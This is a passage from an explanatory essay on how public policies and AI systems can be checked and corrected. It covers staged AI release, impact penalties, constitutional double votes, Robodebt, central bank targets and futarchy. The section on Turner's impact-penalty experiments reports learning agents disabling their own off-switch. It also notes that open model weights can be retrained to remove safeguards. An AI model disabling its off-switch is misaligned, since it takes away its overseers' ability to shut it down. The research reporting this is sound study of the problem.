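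A break-even test takes little time, but someone has to think of the omitted value first. The test favours the status quo if officials look for omitted harms but forget omitted benefits, such as cleaner air from a dam that replaces a coal plant. It also gives developers a reason to split projects. If a company clears a forest in ten stages, the loss at each stage may look too small to reach any threshold, even though the last stage wipes out a species. Officials can prevent this by testing all the stages together.

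### When candidate objectives disagree

Officials who doubt their welfare objective can evaluate the decision under several others. Suppose a project yields a benefit of 100 but destroys a habitat whose value differs under three candidate objectives.

| Objective | Value of the habitat | Net value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +80 |
| B | 60 | +40 |
| C | 300 | −200 |

The project passes by two to one under majority rule. It fails if the values are averaged, because the mean value of the habitat is about 127, and it also fails if approval must be unanimous.

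The majority rule gives the same result whether the habitat is worth 300 or 3 million under C, so it can approve a catastrophe that only one objective accounts for. Averaging takes account of the size of the loss, but it needs a common scale and lets one extreme objective determine the result. In this example, the project fails the averaging rule whenever the habitat is worth more than 220 under C, so C's supporters gain by exaggerating that value.

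A unanimity rule, which approves a project only if it scores better than doing nothing on every objective, protects best against an irreversible loss but is also the most biased towards the status quo. With ten objectives, each independently ruling out 10% of good projects, the rule would block about 65% of them. The bias is easier to accept when officials can redesign the project. For example, a different site that yielded 70 and spared the habitat would score better than doing nothing on all three objectives.

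The results of all these rules depend on who chooses the candidate objectives. Suppose the project's supporters add two variants of objective A that value the habitat at 25 and 30. The majority becomes four to one, and the average value of the habitat falls to 87, so the project now passes under averaging too. Officials should therefore settle the list before they know which projects they will use it to judge. A unanimity rule resists this tactic, but it lets opponents block a project by adding a single objective under which the project fails.

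Planners also face a problem when people disagree about what a policy will do. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) considers a planner who has to combine their beliefs. She adds up everyone's welfare. Because she worries that all their beliefs may be wrong, she also gives some weight to other possible beliefs, and less the further they are from what people think. In one version of the theory, she must respect unanimous judgements about policies whose outcomes everyone values alike. In that version she adopts one person's beliefs and disregards the rest, which Mudekereza calls behaving as a dictator.

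Suppose one expert puts the chance of a flood at 10% and another at 30%. Neither believes the compromise forecast of 20%. Mudekereza's planner regards this compromise as a statistical artefact, backed by less knowledge than either expert's forecast, and chooses 10% or 30%.

The planner can blend beliefs under stricter conditions. People must have different tastes, some of them must share at least one belief, and she must follow a different rule about when to respect their agreement. If the experts gave ranges of 5% to 20% and 15% to 35%, for example, they would share the beliefs from 15% to 20%.

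The theorem suggests that a procedure designed for caution could depend on a single expert's forecast. Officials who use such a procedure should publish which forecast determined the result. The theorem concerns beliefs about consequences, so it does not show that combining habitat values of 20, 60 and 300 leads to dictatorship.

### Releasing in stages

A limited release can provide new evidence about a system's consequences, which comparing objectives cannot. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a developer that can release an AI system to everyone at once or first to a small group, which they call beta testing. After seeing the results, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. In the model, a system's effects are less certain the more it differs from existing systems.

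Let v be what the system is worth to a user, after subtracting the harm it is likely to do that user. Let h be the harm that each additional user is expected to cause every other person, for example by spreading false information. In a society of N households and one developer, an untested general release is best for society only if

h < v / (N + 1)

The developer can charge users up to v and suffers only its own share of the harm, so it will release the system untested whenever h < v. With 99 households and v = 100, the limit on h is 1 for society and 100 for the developer.

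| Expected harm h | Before testing: developer | Before testing: best for society | After testing: developer | After testing: best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| 1 to 100 | Release | Test | Release | Withdraw |
| Above 100 | Test | Test | Withdraw | Withdraw |

The developer and society agree about the safest and the most dangerous systems but disagree about those in between, which a ban on extreme risks would miss. Taxing the developer for the harm it causes could in theory remove this disagreement, but a firm cannot pay for damage greater than its assets, and it may expect less harm than the regulator does. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator require tests and approve or refuse each system based on the results.

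The policy leads to the right decision about any system that already exists, but under fairly mild conditions developers will build systems that are too risky. A developer still bears only a hundredth of the harm from whatever the regulator approves. A threat to refuse every system except the ideal one would not be credible, because once a developer has built another system that does more good than harm, the regulator will want to approve it.

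Testing can lead to more innovation. In an example Guerreiro and colleagues constructed to show this, the unregulated developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6. A planner who had to release the system to everyone at once would choose 0.16, but one who could test it first would choose 10.7, because she could withdraw it if it proved harmful.

The main version of their model assumes that a tiny test group reveals as much as a general release would, and that the developer can reverse the first release. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes both assumptions. In its model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of possible adoption that has happened so far, and adoption may or may not be reversible.

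Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but causes damage of 3 in each period if the technology is harmful. The second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first. If society can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at once when the chance of harm is below 49%. (This follows from the payoffs in Gans's proof. The threshold printed in his January 2024 draft has a sign error.) If adoption is irreversible, the threshold falls to 21%, and above it society should start smaller or not at all.

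The difference matters when a developer chooses between offering a model through an interface, which it can switch off, and publishing the weights, which it cannot recall. On the figures above, a 30% chance of harm would be low enough to justify wide access through an interface but too high to justify immediate publication. A trial through the interface leaves some risks untested, because people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer that plans to publish the weights should therefore have testers try this first.

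Staged release delays the benefits for everyone outside the first group, who may include patients waiting for a useful diagnostic tool. Keeping weights private also prevents outside researchers from examining the model and leaves users dependent on one company. A test requirement can give developers a reason to split a large upgrade into small ones. Suppose the expected harm from an untested upgrade equals the square of its size, and the regulator requires a test when that harm exceeds 4. One upgrade of size 10 has an expected harm of 100 and needs a test. Ten upgrades of size 1 have an expected harm of 1 each and need none, although they lead to the same system. The regulator can remove this incentive by measuring each upgrade from the last tested version.

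### Limiting what a system may do

An AI system that takes thousands of actions a day cannot wait for a person to release each one, so developers may instead build a limit into its decisions. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises a system for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The penalty for action a in situation s is

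Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most reward that the system could expect to earn from then on if it pursued another goal, i. The system then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two other goals, and the system could score 10 on each if it did nothing. A short cut would break a vase and reduce the second score to 4. The penalty is 6 and the divisor is 20, so with λ at 0.67 the short cut reduces the reward by about 0.2. The system will go round the vase unless the short cut gains it more than 0.2.

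The other goals can be random. Turner argues that damage that makes many goals harder to achieve will probably also harm the correct goal, so the developer does not have to know what the reward omits. He tested the method on five small grids, usually with 30 random goals, although five were enough. An ordinary learning system irreversibly pushed a crate into a corner, ran into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The full version of the method avoided all the side effects.

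Its success depended on two details. The first is what the system compares its action with:

- *The starting situation.* The system blocked a pallet that was already moving towards a worker, because it treated any change as its own effect.
- *What would have happened if it had never acted.* The system rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed.
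- *Doing nothing from now on.* The system did neither.

The penalty also counts gains in ability, not only losses. An agent penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch, because staying on made every other goal easier.

Turner reports that the method also works in more complex simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, but these are far simpler than an office or a city. The method is also biased towards inaction. An ambulance dispatcher who compared each journey with doing nothing would be penalised for saving someone's life, because the patient's survival changes what many people can do. If λ is above 1, the system in Turner's grids never finishes its task. The penalty can also miss delayed effects. A simpler version that measured effects only one step ahead disabled the off-switch, because the difference was still small at that point.

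Berdoz and Wattenhofer propose a different limit for an AI system that governs. They call a state of society destructive if even the best possible policy from that point would keep the expected total of discounted future welfare below a floor ω. A *safe policy* is one that, with high probability, takes only actions after which welfare of at least ω is still achievable on average.

Their method works on any AI system, even one whose reasoning nobody understands. Before each decision, a separate program does the following:

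1. It uses a model of society to simulate the futures that each available action could lead to.
2. It asks a sample of people to rate the simulated states and combines their ratings with the power-mean formula.
3. It estimates Q, the welfare now and in future if every later decision were the best one.
4. It allows an action only if Q ≥ γω + U + α, where γ is the discount factor, U is the highest possible rating and α is a margin for errors in the simulation and sampling.

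The formula subtracts U, the largest possible immediate benefit, so that only the future's contribution counts. Otherwise an action could score well by making people very happy for a short time. If ratings go up to 10, γ is 0.9 and ω is 50, an action needs an estimate of at least 55 plus the margin.

The AI system then chooses among the allowed actions. If none remain, it stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer show that society is then very probably not in a destructive state, but someone still has to collect taxes and pay pensions. If the system's model of society is poor, the margin becomes so large that the system may refuse every action.

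A welfare floor is only as reliable as the welfare function used to calculate whether a policy meets it. Suppose a policy would give two people well-being of 9 and 1 in every future year, and the government sets a welfare floor of 4 for each year. The policy passes if the welfare function is the arithmetic mean (5), but fails if it is the geometric mean (3) or the minimum (1).

The check also doesn't detect omissions from the welfare function. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that people can observe and judge the whole state of society. Suppose the raters in the happiness and beauty example notice only happiness. With a floor at the starting happiness of 3, the optimiser could then cut beauty to zero, even though true utility would fall from 6 to 4.25. Sampling more people would reduce α but not reveal the lost beauty.

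An independent limit, such as a minimum area of woodland, would catch this error because it does not use the welfare function. A fixed floor on achievable welfare still works when a harmful action is split into small steps, since every step has to meet it. But the floor permits a slow decline from a much higher level, whereas Turner's penalty applies to every step of that decline.

### Consent given twice

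Some constitutions require important decisions to be made twice. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, can amend a fundamental law only by passing the same proposal before and after a general election. According to the Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), the purpose is to protect democracy by allowing time for reflection and making sure that members have thought through the consequences.

Besides delaying the decision, the election between the two votes gives voters a chance to object and may change who casts the second vote. Suppose each of two parliaments has a 20% chance of approving a harmful amendment. If their errors are independent, the amendment passes only 4% of the time. If the second parliament repeats the first one's reasoning, the chance remains 20%. In practice, the chance falls somewhere in between, because many members keep their seats and voters also consider other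 issues. Requiring a second vote also blocks some good amendments. If each parliament would approve a good one 90% of the time, independent votes would pass it only 81% of the time.

According to ConstitutionNet, Sweden's old rules for amending the constitution required only a simple majority in each of two votes, and a third of the members could call a referendum on a pending amendment, held alongside the election between the votes. In October 2025 the Riksdag gave its first approval to a stricter procedure. According to the Riksdag's *Enhanced protection of democracy and the independence of the courts*, at least half of all members must support an amendment in the first vote and at least two-thirds in the second. Karpmyr (2026) reports in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* that the newly elected Riksdag approved the change on 4 November 2026.

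The new procedure gives just over a third of members a veto on the second vote. That protects the courts from a temporary majority, but it also makes any mistake already in the constitution harder to correct. A later parliament would need two-thirds of its members to repeal the two-thirds rule, even though the rule itself only had to pass under the easier procedure.

The two votes can be close together even with an election between them. A column in The Local warned that a government with a majority could propose to dismantle the constitution, call a snap election and pass the proposal again. An ordinary election can also follow the first vote quickly. Entrevue's *Sweden* (2026) reports that an amendment allowing the state to revoke some dual nationals' citizenship had its first vote in May 2026, went through the election of 13 September and passed its second vote, by 292 to 51, on 11 November,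 about six months after the first. An amendment whose first vote came just after an election would normally wait almost four years for its second. A minimum interval between the votes would prevent such short waits but would also delay urgent corrections.

The citizenship amendment also shows how parts of one decision can receive different scrutiny. It covers, in general terms, people who obtained citizenship with false information or committed crimes that seriously harm the state's vital interests, and it leaves an ordinary law to define those crimes and the procedure for appeals. Two parliaments approved the power, but one vote by an ordinary majority can decide whom it affects. There may be good reasons to keep such detail out of a constitution, but a government could use the same division to avoid a second vote on a contested choice, by putting a broad permission in the constitution and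 leaving the choice to an ordinary law.

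## Correcting public policy between elections

Checks before a decision miss some errors, which then take effect with the policy. Voters can replace the government at the next election, but each has only one vote to judge hundreds of policies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*, Ross (2025) argues that most American voters lack the time and resources to find out how a policy affects them. Ross thinks party labels used to be a reasonable substitute but work less well now that many voters choose a party out of loyalty or dislike. An error in a benefits formula can therefore go uncorrected through several elections.

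Other institutions can act sooner. Their powers vary from country to country, so the table gives only the usual pattern.

| Institution | Who can start it | What it can learn | What it can do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | A person the policy affects, sometimes a campaign group | Evidence from both sides, including documents it orders them to disclose | Overturn an unlawful policy, or suspend it during the case | Months to years, but days for an urgent suspension |
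| Tribunal | A person who disputes a decision about their own case | The facts of that case | Replace that decision | Weeks to months |
| Ombudsman | Someone who complains, or the ombudsman | Official files and interviews | Recommend | Months |
| Audit office | The auditor, sometimes at the legislature's request | Accounts and official records | Report to the legislature | Several months to a year |
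| Legislative committee | Its members or the whole chamber | Testimony from officials, experts and the public | Recommend, and embarrass ministers | Weeks to a year |
| Review clause | A date in the law | Whatever the reviewers collect | Usually recommend | Years until the date, then months |
| Expiry clause | A date in the law | Nothing by itself | End the policy unless the legislature renews it | Often 1 to 10 years |
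| Citizens' assembly | Usually the government or legislature | Expert evidence, and what randomly chosen citizens think of it | Recommend | Several months to a year or more |
| Recall vote | Voters who collect enough signatures | Nothing by itself | Remove an official | Several months |

Most institutions that can stop a policy cannot question its objective. A court generally asks whether officials acted within the law, so a lawful formula that omits something people value may well survive a legal challenge. Similarly, the law governing Britain's National Audit Office forbids it to question the merits of a policy's objectives. If a health ministry ranked hospitals by waiting times, the auditors could report that follow-up care had got worse, but not that the ministry should give it more weight.

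A citizens' assembly can discuss values directly, but others decide what to do with its recommendations. In 2016, Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens to consider the constitutional ban on abortion and other subjects. After five weekends of evidence and discussion, the members recommended a much more liberal abortion law in April 2017. Parliament put repeal to a referendum in May 2018, and 66% voted for it. In France, an assembly of 150 citizens proposed 149 climate measures in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass on nearly all of them unfiltered, but his government weakened or dropped many.

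Recall votes are quick and binding, but they remove a person without changing the formula. Californians replaced their governor this way in 2003 and declined to do so in 2021. Voters could not indicate on either ballot which of the governor's policies they objected to.

### Whether expiry and review clauses change policy

A review clause requires officials to report on a policy by a certain date, but the policy continues whatever they find. An expiry clause ends the policy unless its supporters win a vote to keep it.

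That vote can be a formality. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave the police emergency powers over people who might be infectious, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary provisions. In May 2020 prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong. MPs renewed the provisions that September by 330 votes to 24.

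Expiry dates have more effect when new evidence arrives from outside. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let investigators obtain business records. Congress originally set it to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it several times. The National Security Agency secretly used it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, a practice Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. In May 2015 an appeals court held that the section did not authorise this. The section was due to expire on 1 June, so Congress could not put off the question, and on 2 June it passed a law that ended the bulk collection. Earlier expiry dates had also forced votes, but most people did not yet know about the bulk collection.

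Some expiry dates have little to do with learning. Congress set the 2017 tax cuts for individuals to end after 2025 largely because permanent cuts would have broken Senate rules about long-term deficits. It made most of them permanent in July 2025. A policy can also expire by accident, when a majority wants to renew it but cannot agree on the terms. Expiry dates also give lobbyists a regular occasion to ask for favours in return for support.

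In Texas, a standing commission reviews most state agencies, usually every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. The legislature has abolished dozens of agencies this way, often by moving their work elsewhere, but it continues most of them with changes. The reviews can work even if few agencies are abolished, since a sound agency should pass. A more useful measure would be how often reviewers found a serious fault and the legislature corrected it, but that is harder to count.

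The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, has published two apparently conflicting results on reviews without an expiry date. In 2007 it found that reviews of regulations required by law most often led to no change, whereas voluntary reviews by agencies more often led to action. In 2014 it reported that agencies had revised, clarified or removed rules after more than 90% of 246 reviews under a presidential order. Agencies had largely chosen which rules to review under that order, and presumably chose ones they already wanted to change. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about what happens to rules whose faults an agency would rather not find.

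*AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) attributes some of this inertia to the fact that outsiders can seldom recover why a regulator struck the balance it did. Anyone who wants to reopen a rule therefore has to start the argument again, which well-funded industries can afford more easily than individuals can. The paper proposes a system with separate AI models to represent each affected group's preferences and a published rule for combining them. If facts or values changed, the system would recalculate and alert the regulator to old decisions that needed review.

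Nobody has built such a system, and someone would still have to choose its combining rule. The proposal's example is a vote on where to put several polluting power stations. A simple majority would put them all in one neighbourhood, while a vote weighted by how badly each person would suffer might spread them out.

A regulator could do a simpler version of this without AI by publishing the assumptions behind a rule and the level at which each would change the decision. For instance, Britain's Treasury could state that it will review the discount rate if average growth over ten years falls below 1.5%. The timing of the review would then depend on evidence instead of a fixed date, though the list of triggers could not cover a value nobody had thought to include.

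### Robodebt's two proxies

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Several of the institutions in the table examined the scheme, and most of them failed to stop it.

The law based each welfare payment on what the recipient had actually earned in that fortnight. The tax office had reports from employers, which often gave a single total for the year. National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the department used one to check the other:

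1. It took a person's income from employment for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their earnings.
5. If they did not prove it, the department demanded repayment.

The method works for steady earners but fails for people who move in and out of work, who are most likely to need benefits. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 that fortnight. Ann and Ben each earn $26,000 in a year and report it correctly. Ann earns $1,000 every fortnight and claims the benefit all year. Ben earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims the benefit for the other half.

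| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income in each fortnight on benefit | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit for the year | $3,900 | $7,800 |
| Benefit according to the average | $3,900 | $1,950 |
| Debt raised | $0 | $5,850 |

Ben owes nothing. The department also planned to add a 10% penalty in such cases, which would bring his bill to $6,435. He could use old payslips to prove he didn't owe the money, but the scheme went back about five years, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

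The second proxy was the measure of success. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme. According to passages from the Royal Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, managers judged the scheme by how many reviews they completed and how much money they saved. False debts counted towards both figures just as real ones did. Checking payslips with employers would have made the debts more accurate but reduced the savings.

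The department had used averaging before, but on a small scale and often with the recipient's agreement. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year and contact recipients or employers when the figures disagreed. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about 50 times the earlier rate.

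A 2015 pilot had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to base most debts on averages. It launched the online version without properly evaluating the pilot. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people put through the online version had debts based on averaging.

### How the scheme outlasted its correctors

| Date | Who could have corrected it | What happened |
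|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | They advised that averaging might not comply with the law |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee | It approved a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| July 2016 | Voters | They re-elected the government |
| January to April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman | He reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law |
| From March 2017 | The Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Members set aside individual debts, and the department kept the method |
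| June 2017 | A Senate committee | It recommended putting the scheme on hold, and the government continued |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Its draft advice said that averaging was unlawful, and nobody had it finalised |
| May 2019 | Voters | They re-elected the government |
| September to November 2019 | The Solicitor-General and the Federal Court | The government stopped raising debts from averages alone |

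In February 2015 officials told ministers the scheme would need a change in the law. A few weeks later the proposal prepared for cabinet said it would not. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the submission.

In January 2017, after weeks of press reports about false debts, the department paused the online system to fix operational problems. It resumed after the Ombudsman's report in April. The pause was effectively a hold point, but the Ombudsman wrongly cleared the system. He relied on evidence from two departments, one of which initially gave him a new legal opinion supporting averaging and withheld contrary advice from 2014. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, officials falsely told him they had since changed the scheme to address it. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that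 a second official had intentionally misled him. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal trial.

Ministers then used the Ombudsman's report to answer the press, the opposition and the Senate committee. An oversight body that relies on the department for information can do more harm than one that never investigates, because its approval discredits better evidence from others.

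The tribunal had that better evidence. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, made his first Robodebt ruling in March 2017, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), he says that the tribunal's lower level ruled against the debts 220 times and that the government never appealed. An appeal would have gone to a higher level, whose decisions were public. By not appealing, the department lost individual debts but kept using the method. Any one ruling could look like a dispute about somebody's payslips, and people outside the government couldn't easily see that there were 220.

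The two elections failed to correct Robodebt for different reasons. In July 2016 the department had barely begun to test the online system, so voters had almost nothing to judge. By May 2019 the faults had been public for more than two years, but the scheme had raised debts against about 433,000 people, equivalent to less than 3% of enrolled voters. The election also concerned taxes, climate policy and the choice of prime minister, so a voter who disliked Robodebt might still have preferred the government overall.

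Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019, and their cases led the government to change its policy. In the earlier case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and he concluded in September that averages could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government therefore settled the other case, *Amato*, and agreed to a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averages.

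About four-fifths of the scheme's reviews took place during the delay, after its unfairness and probable illegality had, in the Royal Commission's view, become apparent. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes to several of these links. It said that proposals to cabinet should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. It also said that the tribunal's successor should publish lower-level rulings with wider legal significance, and that officials should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. For automated decisions, it recommended that the government publish the underlying rules so that independent experts can examine them, and consider creating a body to audit the decisions. The government accepted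 all the numbered recommendations, some only in principle. The Anti-Corruption Commission says the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place.

### What could be repaid and what could not

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million of it from some 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government could return that money, and in 2020 it promised to do so and to cancel the unpaid debts. The 2021 class action settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they went without the money. The judge considered the claims for distress weak. He also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, as opposed to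 failing to notice when they should have.

The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the applicants returned to court with a claim of misfeasance in public office, which means harming people by using official power unlawfully, either knowingly or recklessly. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$475 million in compensation, less the litigation funder's fee and some smaller costs. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. For people who asked for an individual assessment, they expect payments to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the first pilots. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services promised that neither tax nor benefit rules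 would reduce the payments, though parliament still had to pass some of the exemptions.

Refunds could not undo the harm people suffered while they were without the money. Some had missed rent or taken on other debts. Many told the court about years of anxiety and the shame of being treated as cheats. Some died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The 2026 settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of a group member's death, though the judge said that no sum could ever be adequate.

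The scheme was judged by its savings, a measure that did not account for distress. After a death, the department sometimes reviewed how it had handled that person's case, but the deaths did not lead it to review the scheme itself.

A longer pause would have cost little by comparison. Even if people had owed the whole A$751 million, collecting it a year later would have cost about A$26 million at a discount rate of 3.5%. The two settlements, with legal and administrative costs, commit the government to as much as A$660 million on top of the refunds. If another year's pause in 2017 would have avoided even half of that, it was worth taking if the chance that the scheme was unlawful exceeded 8%. The government's own lawyers had already questioned whether the scheme was lawful. This calculation also leaves out every harm that money could not repair.

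### Objectives that are meant to be hard to change

Robodebt makes a case for quicker correction, but a government that can change an objective at any time can also change it for bad reasons. Monetary policy is the standard example. Governments like low unemployment before an election, and a burst of unexpected inflation can reduce unemployment for a while. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why a government that acts on this temptation may end up worse off, and Robert Barro and David Gordon later gave the argument a simple form. With invented numbers, suppose the government's score is

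4 × (inflation − expected inflation) − (inflation − 2)² / 2

The first part is the benefit of surprising people, and the rest is the cost of missing an ideal rate of 2%.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 2% | 6% | +8 |
| 6% | 6% | −8 |
| 6% | 2% | −16 |

If people expect 2% inflation, the government does best by choosing 6%, because the surprise creates extra jobs. Once people learn to expect 6%, the extra jobs disappear, but the government still does best by choosing 6%, because 2% would now cause a recession. It would have done better to bind itself to 2% at the start.

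Many countries have therefore given the task to a central bank with a fixed objective. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared industrial countries and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment. This correlation may not be causal, since countries whose voters particularly dislike inflation may both have less of it and choose more independent banks.

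In Canada, the government and the Bank of Canada agree on an inflation target. They adopted the first one in 1991, and since 2001 they have renewed it every five years. Between renewals, the bank sets interest rates to meet the target without intervention from ministers. Before each renewal, the bank publishes research on possible changes. For the 2021 renewal, it compared the 2% target with several alternatives, including a target for average inflation and a dual mandate for inflation and employment, and consulted the public. The government and the bank kept the 2% target, but added that the bank could use the flexibility in its target range to seek as much employment as the economy could sustain. That agreement runs to the end of 2026.

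In the United States, Congress sets the objective of monetary policy, and the Federal Reserve decides how to interpret it. Since 1977 the law has required the Fed to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Fed has defined stable prices as 2% inflation since 2012. In 2020, after years of inflation below that figure, it announced that after such periods it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure then rose to about 7% in 2022. Some economists blame the new strategy for a slow response, which Fed officials dispute. The Fed could raise interest rates without changing its strategy, and it began doing so in March 2022. It dropped the plan to make up for low inflation in its next framework review, completed in August 2025.

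The Fed and the Bank of Canada can respond to events within weeks while keeping the same objective for years. Their periodic reviews are only a partial remedy for a wrong objective, because a review can leave out the most important question, which is whether the target itself is right. The Fed declared its 2% goal outside the scope of its 2025 review, and the governor of the Bank of Canada said in 2025 that the bank would not reconsider its own 2% target for the 2026 renewal. Both banks had a reason to exclude the target, since doubt about it could itself push up inflation expectations, but the exclusion means that neither review would reveal whether 2% is the wrong number.

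Separate statistical agencies also publish inflation figures every month, so the public can see whether a central bank is meeting its target without relying on the bank's own data. Robodebt lacked such a check, and its own managers reported its savings to ministers.

It is less certain that rigid rules protect against capture by organised interests. If officials could reopen a pollution limit whenever somebody asked, the companies that pay lobbyists would ask most often. But Hofweber and colleagues point out that rigid rules favour the same companies, since only they have the resources to get a rule reopened. A rule that industry wrote will also last longer if it is hard to change. Fixed review dates help with both problems, because nobody can lobby for a change between reviews and people with little money know in advance when to make their case.

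### Whether unelected correctors override voters

When unelected judges, auditors or central bankers block a policy that an elected government wants, the judgement of a few people seems to outweigh that of millions. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes this objection to courts striking down legislation. He argues that when citizens disagree in good faith about rights, a vote among their representatives treats them as equals, while a vote among judges counts only the judges' own views.

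The objection is weak against the court in Robodebt. Parliament had based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and officials used an average instead without asking Parliament. The Royal Commission thought that a bill to authorise averaging would have met opposition in Parliament and among the public. If a corrector had insisted on legislation in 2015, elected representatives would have made the decision instead of officials.

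Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, draws a distinction that helps with harder cases. It separates administrative errors, such as bad data or poor calibration, from political ones, such as a failure to decide openly how much fairness to give up for efficiency. Treating an annual average as a fortnightly income was an administrative error, and an unelected body could correct it without making a value judgement. How hard to pursue poor people for small overpayments is a political question. Santoro also warns that audits tend to come too late, after designers have built such choices into a system, and wants legislatures and regulators to limit what the system may optimise before it goes live.

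Even on political questions, a corrector can be useful without having the final word. Britain's unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently. Delay gives opponents time to gather evidence and persuade voters. It suits decisions such as collecting an old debt, where waiting does little harm and acting may do permanent damage. It works poorly in an emergency, and a year's delay may amount to a veto when a government is near the end of its term.

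Requiring public reasons puts pressure on anyone who overrules a corrector. Canada's finance minister can order the central bank to follow a different policy only by publishing a specific written directive, and no minister has ever issued one. Hofweber and colleagues similarly suggest that a regulator who rejected their AI system's recommendation might have to publish an explanation. Such a rule for tribunal decisions would have required the Australian government to explain why it was still using a method that tribunals had ruled against 220 times. Public reasons also expose the correctors' own mistakes. If the Ombudsman had published the two conflicting legal opinions with his report, outside lawyers could have told him which was right.

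A court can also leave the correction to the legislature. Under Britain's Human Rights Act, a court can declare that a statute violates human rights, but the statute stays in force until Parliament changes it. In December 2004 the country's highest court made such a declaration about a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Parliament replaced the law in March 2005 with restrictions that applied to citizens and foreigners alike. This process left the final decision to elected legislators, but it also let the government keep detaining suspects for three more months under a law the court had condemned.

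In Canada, Parliament or a province can pass a law that applies despite certain constitutional rights, but the override lapses after five years unless the legislature re-enacts it. Legislatures normally cannot sit for more than five years, so an election must be held before the override expires. Quebec used this power in 2019 to ban some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work. It held an election in 2022 and renewed the override in 2024. Opponents of the law can say that the procedure failed to protect a minority, while supporters can say that voters had their chance to object.

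## Futarchy: betting markets that pursue a voted welfare measure

In an election, voters judge both what a government is trying to achieve and whether its policies will achieve it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed separating these questions in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), and published a later version in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2013. Under this form of government, which he called *futarchy*, elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and people betting on that measure would determine which policies become law.

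Hanson thinks democracies often adopt bad policies because they make poor use of what people know, while betting markets use it well. He cites a study in which betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in 6 of 8 cases. Another found that markets beat major national polls on US presidential elections 451 times out of 596. Anyone can bet, but people who know little tend to lose their money or stay out.

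### How traders choose a law

1. Representatives define a measure of national welfare, which Hanson calls GDP+. They might start with GDP and add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. Independent agencies publish the results.
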